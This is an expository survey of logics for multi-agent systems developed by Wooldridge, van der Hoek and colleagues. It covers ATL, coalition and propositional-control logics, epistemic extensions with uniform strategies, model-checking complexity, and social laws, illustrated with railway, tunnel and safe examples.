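# Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek on logics of cooperation and normative systems

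## What a coalition can achieve: ATL and coalition logics

Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek are computer scientists who worked together at the University of Liverpool on logics for multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a computer system whose agents, such as programs, robots or trains, make their own choices and may have conflicting aims. From 2002 the two, often with Thomas Ågotnes of Bergen University College, built a series of formal languages in which a designer can state what a group of agents can bring about, so that a computer can check whether the claim is true. Their later logics also start from what a group can achieve, but add what the agents know and rules that remove some of their moves.

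Designers of hardware and software already had Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which treats a system as a branching tree of possible futures. Its formulas combine "on all futures" or "on some future" with a tense such as "always" or "eventually", so a designer can write that on all futures the system never enters a failure state. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, pointed out that CTL is too limited for systems whose parts have separate interests. It can express that a result is inevitable or possible, but not that a particular agent has the power to secure it, because the tree shows which states can follow which but not who chooses.

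### Strategies and the cooperation modality

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* in 1997 and published the full version in 2002. They replaced CTL's "all futures" and "some future" with an operator that names a set of agents. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge built on the resulting logic, ATL.

ATL describes a transition system with a finite set of states, the facts true in each, and the moves that lead from one to another. In every state, each agent has at least one move available. All agents choose at the same time, and their choices together determine the next state. A coalition is any set of agents, from the empty set to the grand coalition of all agents. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each finite history of states. The outcomes of a coalition C's joint strategy are the infinite sequences of states that can occur when each member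 of C follows its strategy and all other agents choose freely.

The cooperation modality ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means that C has a joint strategy that guarantees what follows, whatever the other agents do. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas, and q for the present state, it comes in four forms:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ: C has a joint strategy such that, in every outcome, φ is true in the state right after q.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always φ: C has a joint strategy such that, in every outcome, φ is true in every state, q included.
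- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ until ψ: C has a joint strategy such that every outcome reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true in all the states before it.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually φ: C has a joint strategy such that every outcome reaches a state where φ is true.

CTL is a special case of ATL. The empty coalition makes no choices, so its outcomes are all the possible futures, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all futures". The grand coalition makes every choice and can bring about any single possible future, so its modality means "on some future".

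One example in the 2002 paper is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. Only one of them has a real choice in any state. Outside the gate, the train either stays where it is or requests entry. If it requests entry, the controller grants the request, refuses it or postpones the decision. A train with permission either enters or gives up the permission. Once the train is inside, the controller either keeps the gate closed or reopens it. Reopening the gate returns the system to its starting state.

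In the starting state, CTL can express only that the train enters the gate in some futures and stays out in others. ATL can also express which agents can bring about each outcome. The controller can keep the train out forever by refusing every request, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ always *out of gate* is true. ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ always *out of gate* is also true, since the train can choose never to ask. The train cannot enter without permission, so ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ eventually *in gate* is false, while ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ eventually *in gate* is true. After the controller has granted permission, the train can enter on its own, and ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ next *in gate* becomes true.

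Two systems can have the same possible futures and still differ in who can do what. Alur and colleagues describe a process that sets a true-or-false variable x and an environment that sets another, y. In one version the environment sets y independently of the new value of x, and in the other y may depend on that value. Both versions have the same states and the same possible sequences of states, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in both. But the environment has a strategy for keeping x and y equal at all times only in the second version.

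Cooperation modalities can be nested to express that one coalition can give another an ability. In one sample formula from the 2003 paper, m and w (Mike and Wiebe) can ensure that the reader eventually has the ability to eventually understand.

### How power behaves

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge use two small cases to show how easily ordinary intuitions about "can" go wrong here. One case has two agents and two possible next states. Agent 1 chooses between the states, and agent 2 has a single move that leaves both open. The fact p is true only in one state, and the fact r only in the other. Agent 2 can guarantee "p or r", because one of them is true in each state, but it can guarantee neither p nor r individually, because agent 1 chooses the state. So a coalition may be able to guarantee that at least one of two facts will be true without being able to guarantee either one in particular. The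 exception is the grand coalition, which contains all the agents and so settles the next state completely. If it can guarantee "p or r", it can guarantee at least one of the two.

In the other case, each of two agents picks the number its own die will show, without seeing the other's pick. Agent 1 cannot prevent a match, because agent 2 may pick the same number. Agent 2 cannot force a match either, because agent 1 may pick a different one. So even if a coalition cannot prevent something, the remaining agents may not be able to make it happen. This is because the agents move at the same time. At the railway crossing, the agents take turns, so if all of them together can bring something about in one step, one of them can do it alone. With the dice, the two agents together can make the numbers match, but neither can do so alone.

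What does hold in general is a law for combining powers. If coalitions C and D have no member in common, then

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ and ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ next ψ together imply ⟨⟨C ∪ D⟩⟩ next (φ and ψ).

C makes the moves that guarantee φ, D makes the moves that guarantee ψ, and no agent has to do two things at once. For this to work, C and D must have no members in common. In the case of p and r, agent 1 can guarantee either one but not both, since that would take two different moves in the same state. For the same reason, a coalition that can keep "if φ then ψ" true for ever, and can also make φ true in the next state, may still be unable to make ψ true there.

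The law implies that adding members to a coalition never reduces its power over the next state, because the newcomers at worst contribute nothing. It also implies that two coalitions with no common member cannot guarantee contradictory results, because otherwise their union could bring about a contradiction.

### Model checking and its cost

Model checking means deciding by computer whether a given formula is true in a given transition system. To find the states in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually φ is true, an ATL model checker works backwards from the states where φ is already true. It repeatedly adds every state from which C can force the next state to be in the set collected so far, and stops when there are no more states to add.

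In the railway crossing example, the program evaluates ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ eventually *in gate* by starting with the state in which the train is inside. It then adds the state in which the train has permission, because the train can choose to enter from there. It cannot add the state in which a request is pending, because the controller may refuse, so it cannot add the starting state either. The search ends with two of the four states. If the coalition also includes the controller, the same procedure collects all four.

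The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. This is as good as CTL, which had become popular in industry because it could be checked quickly, and researchers had already built a model checker for ATL, called MOCHA. But engineers usually describe a system by its variables rather than listing its states, and a system with 30 true-or-false variables can have more than a billion states. A method that takes time proportional to the number of states may therefore take time exponential in the length of the engineer's description.

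Complexity theory sorts problems by how their cost grows with the length of the input. Four classes matter for these logics:

- P: a computer can solve the problem in a time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP: every "no" answer has a short proof of that kind.
- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

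P is contained in both NP and co-NP, and both of these are contained in PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Alur and colleagues note that, for systems described by true-or-false variables, checking whether *some* next state meets a condition is in NP, and checking whether *all* next states do is in co-NP. Checking whether a coalition can force the condition in the next step may require PSPACE or more, even with only two agents. This problem is harder because it alternates between a choice by the coalition and every possible reply to it.

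### From Pauly's logic to the control of variables

At about the same time as ATL, Marc Pauly developed a simpler logic of the same kind. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) attached to every state a game in which all agents move at once and the outcome is the next state. A formula of his Coalition Logic can express that a coalition can force the next state to satisfy φ. The logic has no "always" or "until" operators, so it is in effect the part of ATL that covers only the next step.

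Coalition logic is small enough that its rules of power are easy to see. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge restate Pauly's axioms for it in *Quantified Coalition Logic* (2007). The central axiom is the law for disjoint coalitions. Another says that the grand coalition, which contains every agent, can bring about φ unless the empty coalition can guarantee its negation, meaning that φ will be false whatever the agents do. A third says that the grand coalition cannot bring about a contradiction. There is also a rule that a coalition able to secure φ can secure whatever follows logically from φ. With two more technical axioms and ordinary propositional reasoning, the system is sound and complete, which means that it derives exactly those formulas that are true in every model of the intended kind.

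Pauly also showed that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model, is PSPACE-complete for Coalition Logic. He attributed this complexity to agents' ability to combine their strategies when they form a coalition. Without this ability, the problem would be NP-complete.

In both ATL and Pauly's logic, the modeller writes agents' powers into the transition system without explaining where they come from. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge offered an explanation in "On the Logic of Cooperation and Propositional Control", a 2005 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They got the idea from MOCHA, which requires the user to assign each variable to one agent. Their Coalition Logic of Propositional Control, or CL-PC, divides a fixed set of true-or-false variables among the agents, so that exactly one agent controls each variable. An agent acts by choosing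 values for its own variables, and a coalition can choose values for all the variables its members control.

The basic operator in CL-PC, written as a diamond, is weaker than ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. It means that C can make φ true by resetting its own variables while all the other variables keep their present values. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010) call this contingent ability in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*. The matching box means that φ stays true however C sets its variables.

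Suppose that agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls q, and that at present p is false and q is true. The formula ◇₁(p and q) is true because agent 1 can make p true, but the outcome depends on agent 2 keeping q true. Combining the two operators expresses a power that does not depend on agent 2's choice. The formula ◇₁□₂φ means that agent 1 has a setting of p after which φ holds for every setting of q. CL-PC defines ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ as this formula instead of taking it as primitive. In larger systems, the diamond is indexed by the coalition and the box by everyone outside it. The table shows some results for the two-agent case.

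| Result | Agent 1, if q stays true | Agent 1, whatever agent 2 does | Agent 2, whatever agent 1 does | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | no | yes |
| not q | no | no | yes | yes |
| p and q | yes | no | no | yes |
| p or q | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p and q have the same value | yes | no | no | yes |
| p and q have different values | yes | no | no | yes |

The last two rows repeat the dice example with two faces instead of six. Neither agent can force a match or a mismatch, although each could bring about either one if the other's choice were fixed.

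Control over a compound statement can come and go in the same way. In CL-PC, an agent controls φ when it has the contingent ability to make φ true and the contingent ability to make it false. Agent 1 controls "p and q" as long as q is true. If agent 2 makes q false, agent 1 can no longer make the statement true, so it loses control even though each agent still has the same variables. Control of a single variable is stable because an agent controls p exactly when p is one of its own variables.

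The 2005 article gave a complete axiomatisation. The control axioms that the 2010 paper takes from it are close to common sense. An agent that controls p can flip p without changing any fact that does not involve p. A statement stays true however one group and then another set their variables exactly when it stays true however the two groups set them together. Since the allocation is fixed, the axioms of CL-PC can list who controls what. Every statement about ability therefore reduces to a statement about variables. In the example, "agent 1 is contingently able to make p and q true" is equivalent to q.

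Even with this reduction, model checking and satisfiability for CL-PC are both PSPACE-complete, as van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005) report in *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control*. CL-PC cannot match ATL's proportional running time because a CL-PC model lists only the agents, the variables, the allocation and the present values, and with n variables this short description stands for 2ⁿ possible states. To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, a program has to determine whether C's variables have a setting such that φ holds for all settings of the rest, and evaluating chains of "there is" and "for all" over true-or-false variables is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem.

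CL-PC achieves its clarity by modelling power narrowly, as exclusive control of variables. Many real abilities depend on shared resources or on access that several agents have at once, which this model does not describe well. In *On Logics of Strategic Ability Based on Propositional Control* (2016), Belardinelli and Herzig identified a class of ATL's game structures with the same expressive power as CL-PC, and then relaxed some of CL-PC's assumptions.

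Van der Hoek and Wooldridge were more troubled by CL-PC's fixed allocation of variables, since organisations transfer power all the time. Their extension, DCL-PC, adds operations of the form "agent i gives variable p to agent j", which a designer can chain, repeat or make conditional. If agent 1 in the example gives p to agent 2, then agent 2 alone can secure every row of the table. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to change what others control "second-order control", and they proved that model checking and satisfiability remain PSPACE-complete for DCL-PC. CL-PC also omits what agents want. In *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control* (2009), Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge added preferences over outcomes to apply the logic to problems of social choice.

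### Quantifying over coalitions

In all the logics so far, a formula has to name each coalition individually. Many natural statements about power instead describe kinds of coalition, for example that some coalition can achieve a goal, that any majority can, or that no coalition can without agent i. With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so a formula that lists them soon becomes too long to write.

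Ågotnes and colleagues replaced the name of the coalition with a description of it, which they call a coalition predicate. The two basic predicates are "is a subset of C" and "contains all of C", and one can combine them with "not" and "or". The two operators of Quantified Coalition Logic (QCL) are ⟨P⟩φ, which means that some coalition fitting P can bring about φ, and [P]φ, which means that every coalition fitting P can. For example, an agent i has a veto over φ when no coalition without i can bring about φ, and one short formula expresses this however many agents there are. With a further predicate, "has at least n members", one can also write that some coalition of at least n members can bring about φ.

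Majority voting between two outcomes illustrates the logic. Any majority must be able to select either outcome, so [majority]φ must be true whether φ is the first outcome or the second. Smaller groups must not be able to select either outcome, so ⟨not a majority⟩φ must be false in both cases. These requirements are compatible with the law for disjoint coalitions only because any two majorities share a member. If any third of the voters could choose the outcome, two separate thirds could force contradictory results.

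The procedure must also produce exactly one winner, no matter what anybody does. The published formulas are weaker than this requirement because they use ⟨any⟩, and so state only that some coalition can secure a single winner. The operator [any] expresses the full requirement because it covers every coalition, including the empty one.

In a vote among 21 people, there are 1,048,576 coalitions of eleven or more. A direct translation from Quantified Coalition Logic (QCL) into Coalition Logic has to list all of them. The list can be limited to coalitions of exactly eleven, since larger ones inherit their power, but that still leaves 352,716. In QCL, only one number in the formula changes with the number of voters.

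QCL adds nothing to what Coalition Logic can express, since one can always list the coalitions instead, but its formulas can be exponentially shorter. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that there is an infinite sequence of QCL formulas for which every equivalent Coalition Logic formula has length at least 2^n, where n is the length of the QCL formula. The theorem covers a very wide class of models, including some in which a larger coalition can do less than a smaller one. In ordinary games, where every agent always has a move, part of the saving disappears, because "some coalition can bring about φ" then means that the grand coalition can, and Coalition Logic expresses that with one short formula.

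The shorter formulas are no harder to check. When the transition system lists its states explicitly, QCL model checking takes polynomial time, as it does for Coalition Logic. When the system is described in a compact language of the kind that real model checkers use, model checking is PSPACE-complete for both logics. Deciding whether any coalition satisfies a given predicate is NP-complete, even with the predicate for size. That case is less obvious because the number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, while a list of a million agents is too long to serve as a short proof. The argument therefore relies on a compact way of encoding the coalition.

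The language of predicates is still limited, because it is built from fixed sets of named agents and the number of agents in a coalition. *Higher-Order Coalition Logic*, by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, later made quantification over coalitions more general by allowing a formula to pick out the coalition of all agents with a given property.

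## What a coalition can achieve given what it knows: ATEL

ATL places no limit on what agents can see. A strategy may prescribe different actions in two states even if the agent cannot tell them apart. In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002) added knowledge to ATL to plan for goals about what agents know, such as Alice's goal of making Bob know the combination of a safe. They called the result Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic (ATEL). The idea was that a coalition has a plan for such a goal when the formula stating that it can reach the goal is true, so a model checker could test whether a plan exists.

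### Knowledge and ability in one language

ATEL keeps ATL's transition system and adds, for each agent, a relation that links the states the agent cannot tell apart. These links divide the states into groups, and all the states in a group look the same to the agent. Three operators use the links:

- K_a φ, "agent a knows φ": φ is true in every state that a cannot tell apart from the present one, the present one included.
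- "Everyone in C knows φ": K_a φ is true for every member a of C.
- "It is common knowledge in C that φ": φ is true in every state at the end of any chain of links from the present state, where each link may belong to any member of C.

Common knowledge is much stronger than knowledge that everyone has. Suppose a lamp is red, amber or green, agent 1 cannot tell red from amber, and agent 2 cannot tell amber from green. When the lamp is red, both agents know that it is not green. But agent 1 considers amber possible, and if the lamp were amber, agent 2 would consider green possible. So it is not common knowledge that the lamp is not green.

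Combined with cooperation modalities, these operators can express how knowledge and power depend on each other. The formula

K_a p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually K_b p

means that if a knows p, then a can make b know p. A designer can require this of a system in which a must be able to report to b. In a security protocol, the requirement may be that a and b can bring it about that both of them know a message in the next state while a third agent, c, still does not.

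Knowledge can also be a precondition for acting. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge considered how to express that an agent a must know a safe's combination to open it. The formula "if a can eventually open the safe, then a knows the combination" is too strong, because a may learn the combination later. They preferred to replace "eventually" with "next", so that a must know the combination only when a can open the safe at the next step.

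Agents can also pool what they know. In one of their examples, agent 1 knows p and also knows that q implies r, while agent 2 knows that p implies q. Neither can derive r alone. Agent 1 announces p, agent 2 replies that p implies q, agent 1 adds that q implies r, and then both know r. Logicians call r distributed knowledge even before the exchange, because it follows from what the two agents know together.

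### The model-checking algorithm

The algorithm for ATEL starts with the smallest parts of a formula and works outwards, finding the set of states in which each part is true. For K_a φ, it keeps a state only if φ is true in all the states that agent a cannot tell apart from it. For common knowledge of φ in a group, it first finds every state that can be reached through a chain in which some member of the group cannot tell each state from the next, then checks that φ is true in all of them.

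To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always φ, the program starts with all the states in which φ is true. It then drops every state from which C cannot force the next state to be in the set. Each deletion can leave C without a safe move in another state, so the program repeats this step until it drops nothing more. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which C can keep φ true for at least n steps. The process must end because there are finitely many states, and C can keep φ true forever from the states that remain.

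At the railway crossing with one train and a gate controller, φ can be *out of gate*, which is true in three of the four states: the starting state, the state with a request pending and the state where the train has permission. If the coalition is the controller alone, the program drops the permission state, because the train may enter from there. It keeps the other two, because the controller can refuse every request. If the coalition is empty, the program also drops the pending state, because the controller may grant the request, and then the starting state, because the train may make one. No state remains, so from every state there is some future in which the train enters.

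Van der Hoek and Wooldridge proved that model checking for ATEL is P-complete. The problem is at least as hard as model checking for ATL, which ATEL contains, and the knowledge operators add only polynomial work. By this measure, a designer could reason about knowledge without giving up the fast model checking that had made CTL and ATL attractive.

### Two trains and a tunnel

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge tried the logic out on a system that Alur and colleagues had already modelled in MOCHA, the model checker for ATL. An eastbound and a westbound train run on separate circular tracks, which both pass through a tunnel with room for only one train. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting at it or inside it, and can stay in the same position for any length of time. Each end of the tunnel has a traffic light, and both lights start red. When a train signals its arrival, the controller turns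 that train's light green if the other light is red. When the train signals that it has left the tunnel, the controller turns its light red again.

MOCHA has no operators for knowledge, so van der Hoek and Wooldridge translated claims about knowledge into ATL. They assumed that an agent cannot tell two system states apart when its local state (its program position and its own variables) is the same in both. A train in local state s therefore knows φ exactly when φ is true in every reachable system state where the train's local state is s. ATL can express this condition with the empty coalition and the "always" operator.

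Van der Hoek and Wooldridge used MOCHA to confirm that a train in the tunnel always knows that the other train is outside. Two further checks failed, showing that when one train is outside the tunnel, the other may be either inside or outside. They concluded that a train knows the other is outside only when it is itself in the tunnel.

This result depends on the train being able to observe only its own position. If a waiting train could also see its own light, it would know from a green light that the other train is not in the tunnel. The controller gives a green light only when the opposing light is red, and the opposing light stays green while the other train is inside.

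They also checked which coalitions can bring about this knowledge. All three agents together can always get a given train into the tunnel eventually, and so make it know that the other train is outside. No smaller coalition can guarantee this. To check this, they translated "C can make a know φ" as "there is a local state that carries the information φ, and C can get a into that state". This is too strict in general, because a coalition may be able to guarantee that agent a reaches one of several such states without being able to choose which. It makes no difference here, because the tunnel is the only position that carries the information.

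### A safe with two codes

ATEL's fast model checking depends on treating knowledge and strategy separately. The links between states determine what an agent knows but do not restrict its strategies. Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* (2007) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Pierre-Yves Schobbens. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and walks away. A robber in the vault, who cannot tell which code the banker has set, then has to type a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in.

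| Robber's action | The code is 0 | The code is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | the safe opens | the robber is in jail |
| Type 1 | the robber is in jail | the safe opens |

Neither action works in both states, so the robber has no reliable way to open the safe. But an ATEL strategy can prescribe "type 0" when the code is 0 and "type 1" when the code is 1. This makes ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually *open* true even before the banker has set the code. "The robber knows that it can open the safe" is also true, because the formula is true in every state that the robber considers possible.

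An agent can carry out a strategy only if it is uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. Without this restriction, ATEL formulas can mislead a designer. The requirement "if a can open the safe in the next state, then a knows the combination" is false for the robber, although the robber can open the safe only by luck. The same problem arises in *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026), where a blocker deletes connections in a network to stop a runner from reaching a goal. If the blocker knows only that the runner is in one of two places, it may delete the wrong connection, but under ATEL's original definition it knows that it can win.

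Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had seen part of the difficulty in 2003. They wrote that a rational agent should have the same choices in states it cannot tell apart, and that it should make the same choice in them. The second condition, uniformity, seemed to them to have no counterpart in the language of ATEL, which can express that an agent *can* bring something about but not that it *will*. They did not include uniformity in the definition of the cooperation modality.

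The condition as they wrote it would also have allowed the robber's strategy. In their transition systems, a choice has no name and is the set of next states it leaves open. The robber therefore has the same two choices whatever the code is, "the safe opens" and "jail", and can make the first in both states. Ruling this out requires naming the actions, so that "type 0" counts as the same action under either code.

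Ågotnes's *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2006) corrected a claim by Wooldridge and van der Hoek about the first condition. They had suggested that if an agent has the same choices in states it cannot tell apart, then whenever it can bring something about, it knows that it can. In Ågotnes's counterexample, an agent cannot tell two states apart, and each state leads only back to itself. The agent has the same single action in both, and p is true only in the first. In the first state the agent can guarantee that p will be true next, but it does not know this because it cannot rule out being in the second.

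No ATEL formula can express that an agent has the same actions in states it cannot tell apart. Ågotnes proved this by giving the agent an extra action in one of two such states, with the same effect as the action it already had. The available actions then differ between the states, but every ATEL formula keeps its truth value.

Ågotnes therefore proposed ATEL-A, in which a cooperation modality can name actions as well as agents. It distinguishes "the robber knows that some action will open the safe", which is true once the banker has set the code, from "the robber knows that typing 0 will open the safe", which is false. Model checking still takes polynomial time. But the named actions apply only to the next step, so ATEL-A does not cover knowledge of a longer plan.

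### Knowing the right strategy

Wojciech Jamroga's first repair, in 2003, restricted the cooperation modality to uniform strategies. This gives the right answer before the banker has set the code, because no uniform strategy works for both codes. But once the code is 0, the uniform strategy "type 0 whatever the code is" opens the safe, and once the code is 1, "type 1 whatever the code is" does. Either way, the robber has a successful uniform strategy, and even knows that it has one. So under this definition the robber cannot open the safe at first, but gains the ability just by waiting for the banker to set the code.

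Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) identified what was missing: an agent can know that it has a suitable strategy without knowing which strategy it is. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the next:

- The agent knows a particular uniform strategy that will succeed.
- The agent knows that some uniform strategy will succeed, but may not know which.
- Some uniform strategy will succeed, but the agent may not know this.
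- The agent may happen to act in a way that succeeds, even if no uniform strategy prescribes that behaviour.

ATEL's cooperation modality expresses only the last of these. This is all the robber has before the banker sets the code. Afterwards the robber also knows that some uniform strategy will succeed, but never knows which one.

Van der Hoek, who had helped to create ATEL, worked with Jamroga to repair it. They proposed Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic (ATOL) for agents with limited memory. In ATOL, a strategy has to be uniform and succeed from every state that the agents who select it consider possible. They also objected that ATEL is inconsistent about memory, because its strategies can depend on the whole history while its knowledge operators depend only on the present state. Their second logic, ATEL-R*, can describe agents with perfect recall, who remember everything they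 have observed.

Schobbens (2004) treated information and memory as independent choices. Agents may have perfect or imperfect information, and perfect recall or none, which gives four versions of ATL. In ATLir, the version with imperfect information and no recall, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that C has a uniform joint strategy that every member knows will achieve φ. Jamroga and Ågotnes praise its simplicity but point out that it cannot express that the strategy is common knowledge, or that the members could find it by pooling their information.

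ATOL can express both, but it needs a separate modality for each way in which a group might recognise a strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to build such statements from simpler parts. In their Constructive Strategic Logic, a formula can be true in a set of states as well as in a single one. Agent a *constructively knows* that it can achieve φ when one uniform strategy achieves φ from every state that a considers possible. Ordinary knowledge requires only that each of these states has a successful strategy, which may differ between states. So once the banker has set the code, the robber has ordinary but not constructive knowledge of being able to open the safe.

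The same idea applies to groups. In one of their examples, a company has to decide when and how to start production but cannot tell whether the market is an oligopoly, favours small firms, or is bad. One outside expert can recognise an oligopoly but cannot tell the other two states apart. A second can recognise a bad market but cannot tell an oligopoly from a market that favours small firms. When the market favours small firms, neither expert can identify the right strategy alone, but they can if they combine what they know. In the logic, the experts then have constructive distributed knowledge that the company can succeed.

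An agent can constructively know a negation that is false. Suppose that the agent cannot tell two states apart and that p is true in only one of them. Then p is not true in the set of both states, so "not p" is true in the set, and the agent constructively knows "not p" even in the state where p is true. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that a small restriction on where negations may appear removes such cases without reducing what the logic can express.

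Even common knowledge of a successful strategy does not always ensure success. Suppose the two agents in the dice example both want their numbers to match. It is common knowledge that the joint strategy "both pick 1" would succeed, and that "both pick 2" would too. Unless the agents have agreed on which number to pick, they may pick different ones.

An agent may also need to know which strategies the others are using, but ATEL's links between states do not record this. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) included each agent's current strategy in the state, so that a formula can express what an agent would know if it knew another's strategy. In a card game in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), player b knows player a's strategy, so b can infer the rank of a's card from a's action. This is not enough for a to choose that action safely, because a may not know that b knows the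 strategy.

### The price of imperfect information

These repairs make model checking harder, because the procedure for "always" no longer works. That procedure checks each state separately, and it assumes that C can keep φ true for ever exactly when φ is true now and C can force the next state to be one from which it can keep φ true for ever. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that this fails for uniform strategies. Before the banker sets the code, the robber is not in jail, and whichever code the banker sets, the robber then has a uniform strategy that avoids jail. But no single uniform strategy avoids jail under both codes.

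A model checker therefore has to consider whole strategies. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for agents without memory. The checker guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions the strategy never uses, and uses the ordinary CTL method to check that the goal is met on all remaining futures. It does this for each cooperation modality in the formula, starting with the innermost.

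Jamroga and Dix proved that model checking for ATLir is complete for the class Δ₂P, correcting their own earlier claim. Δ₂P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can also consult a solver for problems in NP. So model checking for ATLir has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Model checking for ATOL and Constructive Strategic Logic has the same complexity, so being able to say how a group recognises its strategy does not make model checking harder by this measure.

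If agents with imperfect information also have perfect recall, model checking is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Jamroga and Ågotnes gave this as their main reason for studying strategies without memory, though at the time it was widely believed but not yet established. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) took it as established and looked for restricted cases that a program can still decide.

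Researchers have also looked for ways to make checking practical. The algorithm in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* searches through the possible uniform strategies and returns one that works, if there is one. MOCHA reported only that a strategy existed. Kurpiewski and colleagues translated ATLir formulas into others that take less computation to check and give lower and upper bounds on the truth of the original, and they tested the method on the card game bridge. The original ATEL can help in a similar way, because if a coalition cannot reach a goal even with strategies that ignore the limits on what its members can see, it cannot reach it with uniform ones.

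The Δ₂P result assumes a list of all the states. For systems described more compactly, an earlier result had placed the problem for ATLir in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) corrects that result. It proves that when a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, the problem is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a solver for NEXP. If the strategy has to succeed from every state that the agents consider possible, the problem is already this hard for one-step Coalition Logic. When agents have perfect information, the Coalition Logic problem is only PSPACE-complete for compactly described systems.

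## Designing rules: social laws and Normative Temporal Logic

The logics described so far take the agents' available moves as given. A designer can change a system by forbidding some of those moves, as road rules do when they make everyone drive on the same side. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the first such framework for multi-agent systems in 1992. Their social law is a list of constraints, each forbidding one action in a given set of states. Each agent has certain focal states, and a law is *useful* if, when everyone follows it, every agent can still get from any of its focal states to any other. Deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete.

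### Objectives and behavioural constraints

Usefulness is a single fixed goal. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, published in 2007, let the designer choose any goal that ATL can express. A social law in their framework has two parts:

- The objective is an ATL formula φ.
- The behavioural constraint β lists, for each action, the states in which agents may not perform it. It must leave every agent at least one action in every state.

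The designer implements β by deleting from the transition system every move in which some agent performs a forbidden action. The law is effective if φ is then true in every state that the system can still reach from its starting state. The effectiveness problem is to decide whether a given law is effective, the feasibility problem is to decide whether any behavioural constraint would achieve a given objective, and the synthesis problem is to find one that does.

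Their example is the tunnel from the previous section, without the controller and the lights. Both trains start away from the tunnel. At every step, each train either idles or moves to its next state, going from away to waiting, then into the tunnel, then back to away. The objective is that the two trains are never in the tunnel together.

The first law, β1, gives the westbound train priority. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train must idle. A waiting train must also idle while the other is in the tunnel. These rules forbid every move that leads to a crash, so β1 is effective. β2, which forbids either train from ever moving, is also effective.

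Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore refined the objective. Besides avoiding a crash, each train must be able to do three things whatever the other train does: eventually be waiting when it is away, eventually enter the tunnel safely when it is waiting, and leave at the next step when it is inside. β2 fails this test. They proposed β3, which is β1 plus a ban on idling in the tunnel. A stricter law, β4, leaves each train only one action in every state the system visits under that law.

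| Eastbound train | Westbound train | β1 | β3 | β4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| away | away | free choice | free choice | both move |
| waiting | waiting | eastbound idles | eastbound idles | eastbound idles, westbound moves |
| waiting | in | eastbound idles | eastbound idles, westbound moves | both move |
| in | away | free choice | eastbound moves | eastbound moves, westbound idles |
| in | waiting | westbound idles | eastbound moves, westbound idles | never reached |
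| away | in | free choice | westbound moves | never reached |

Van der Hoek and colleagues present β3 as effective for the refined objective, but the transition table for the same system in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems* shows that both trains can be waiting after one step. The eastbound train must then idle, but β3 allows the westbound train to idle indefinitely too, so the eastbound train has no strategy that guarantees it will enter the tunnel. The westbound train would presumably move if it had somewhere to go, but the cooperation modality requires a strategy to work whatever the other agents legally do. Banning the westbound train from idling while both wait fixes this problem. The westbound train then enters at once and leaves at the next step, after which the eastbound train can go in.

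The law β4 meets the refined objective by imposing a fixed timetable. First, both trains move from away to waiting. The westbound train then enters the tunnel while the eastbound train idles. Next, the eastbound train enters as the westbound train leaves. Finally, the eastbound train leaves while the westbound train idles, and both are away again. Each train passes through the tunnel once every four steps. The formula "the eastbound train can eventually enter" is true under β4, but only because the train will enter regardless. Because β4 leaves only one possible future, every coalition, including the empty one, has the same power. An objective about abilities therefore does not ensure that agents have any choice.

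### What a ban preserves

Removing moves has a predictable effect on universal objectives, which concern all possible futures, and existential objectives, which concern the existence of some future. In ATL, universal objectives use only the modality of the empty coalition, and existential objectives use only that of the grand coalition. In both, "not" may apply only to basic facts.

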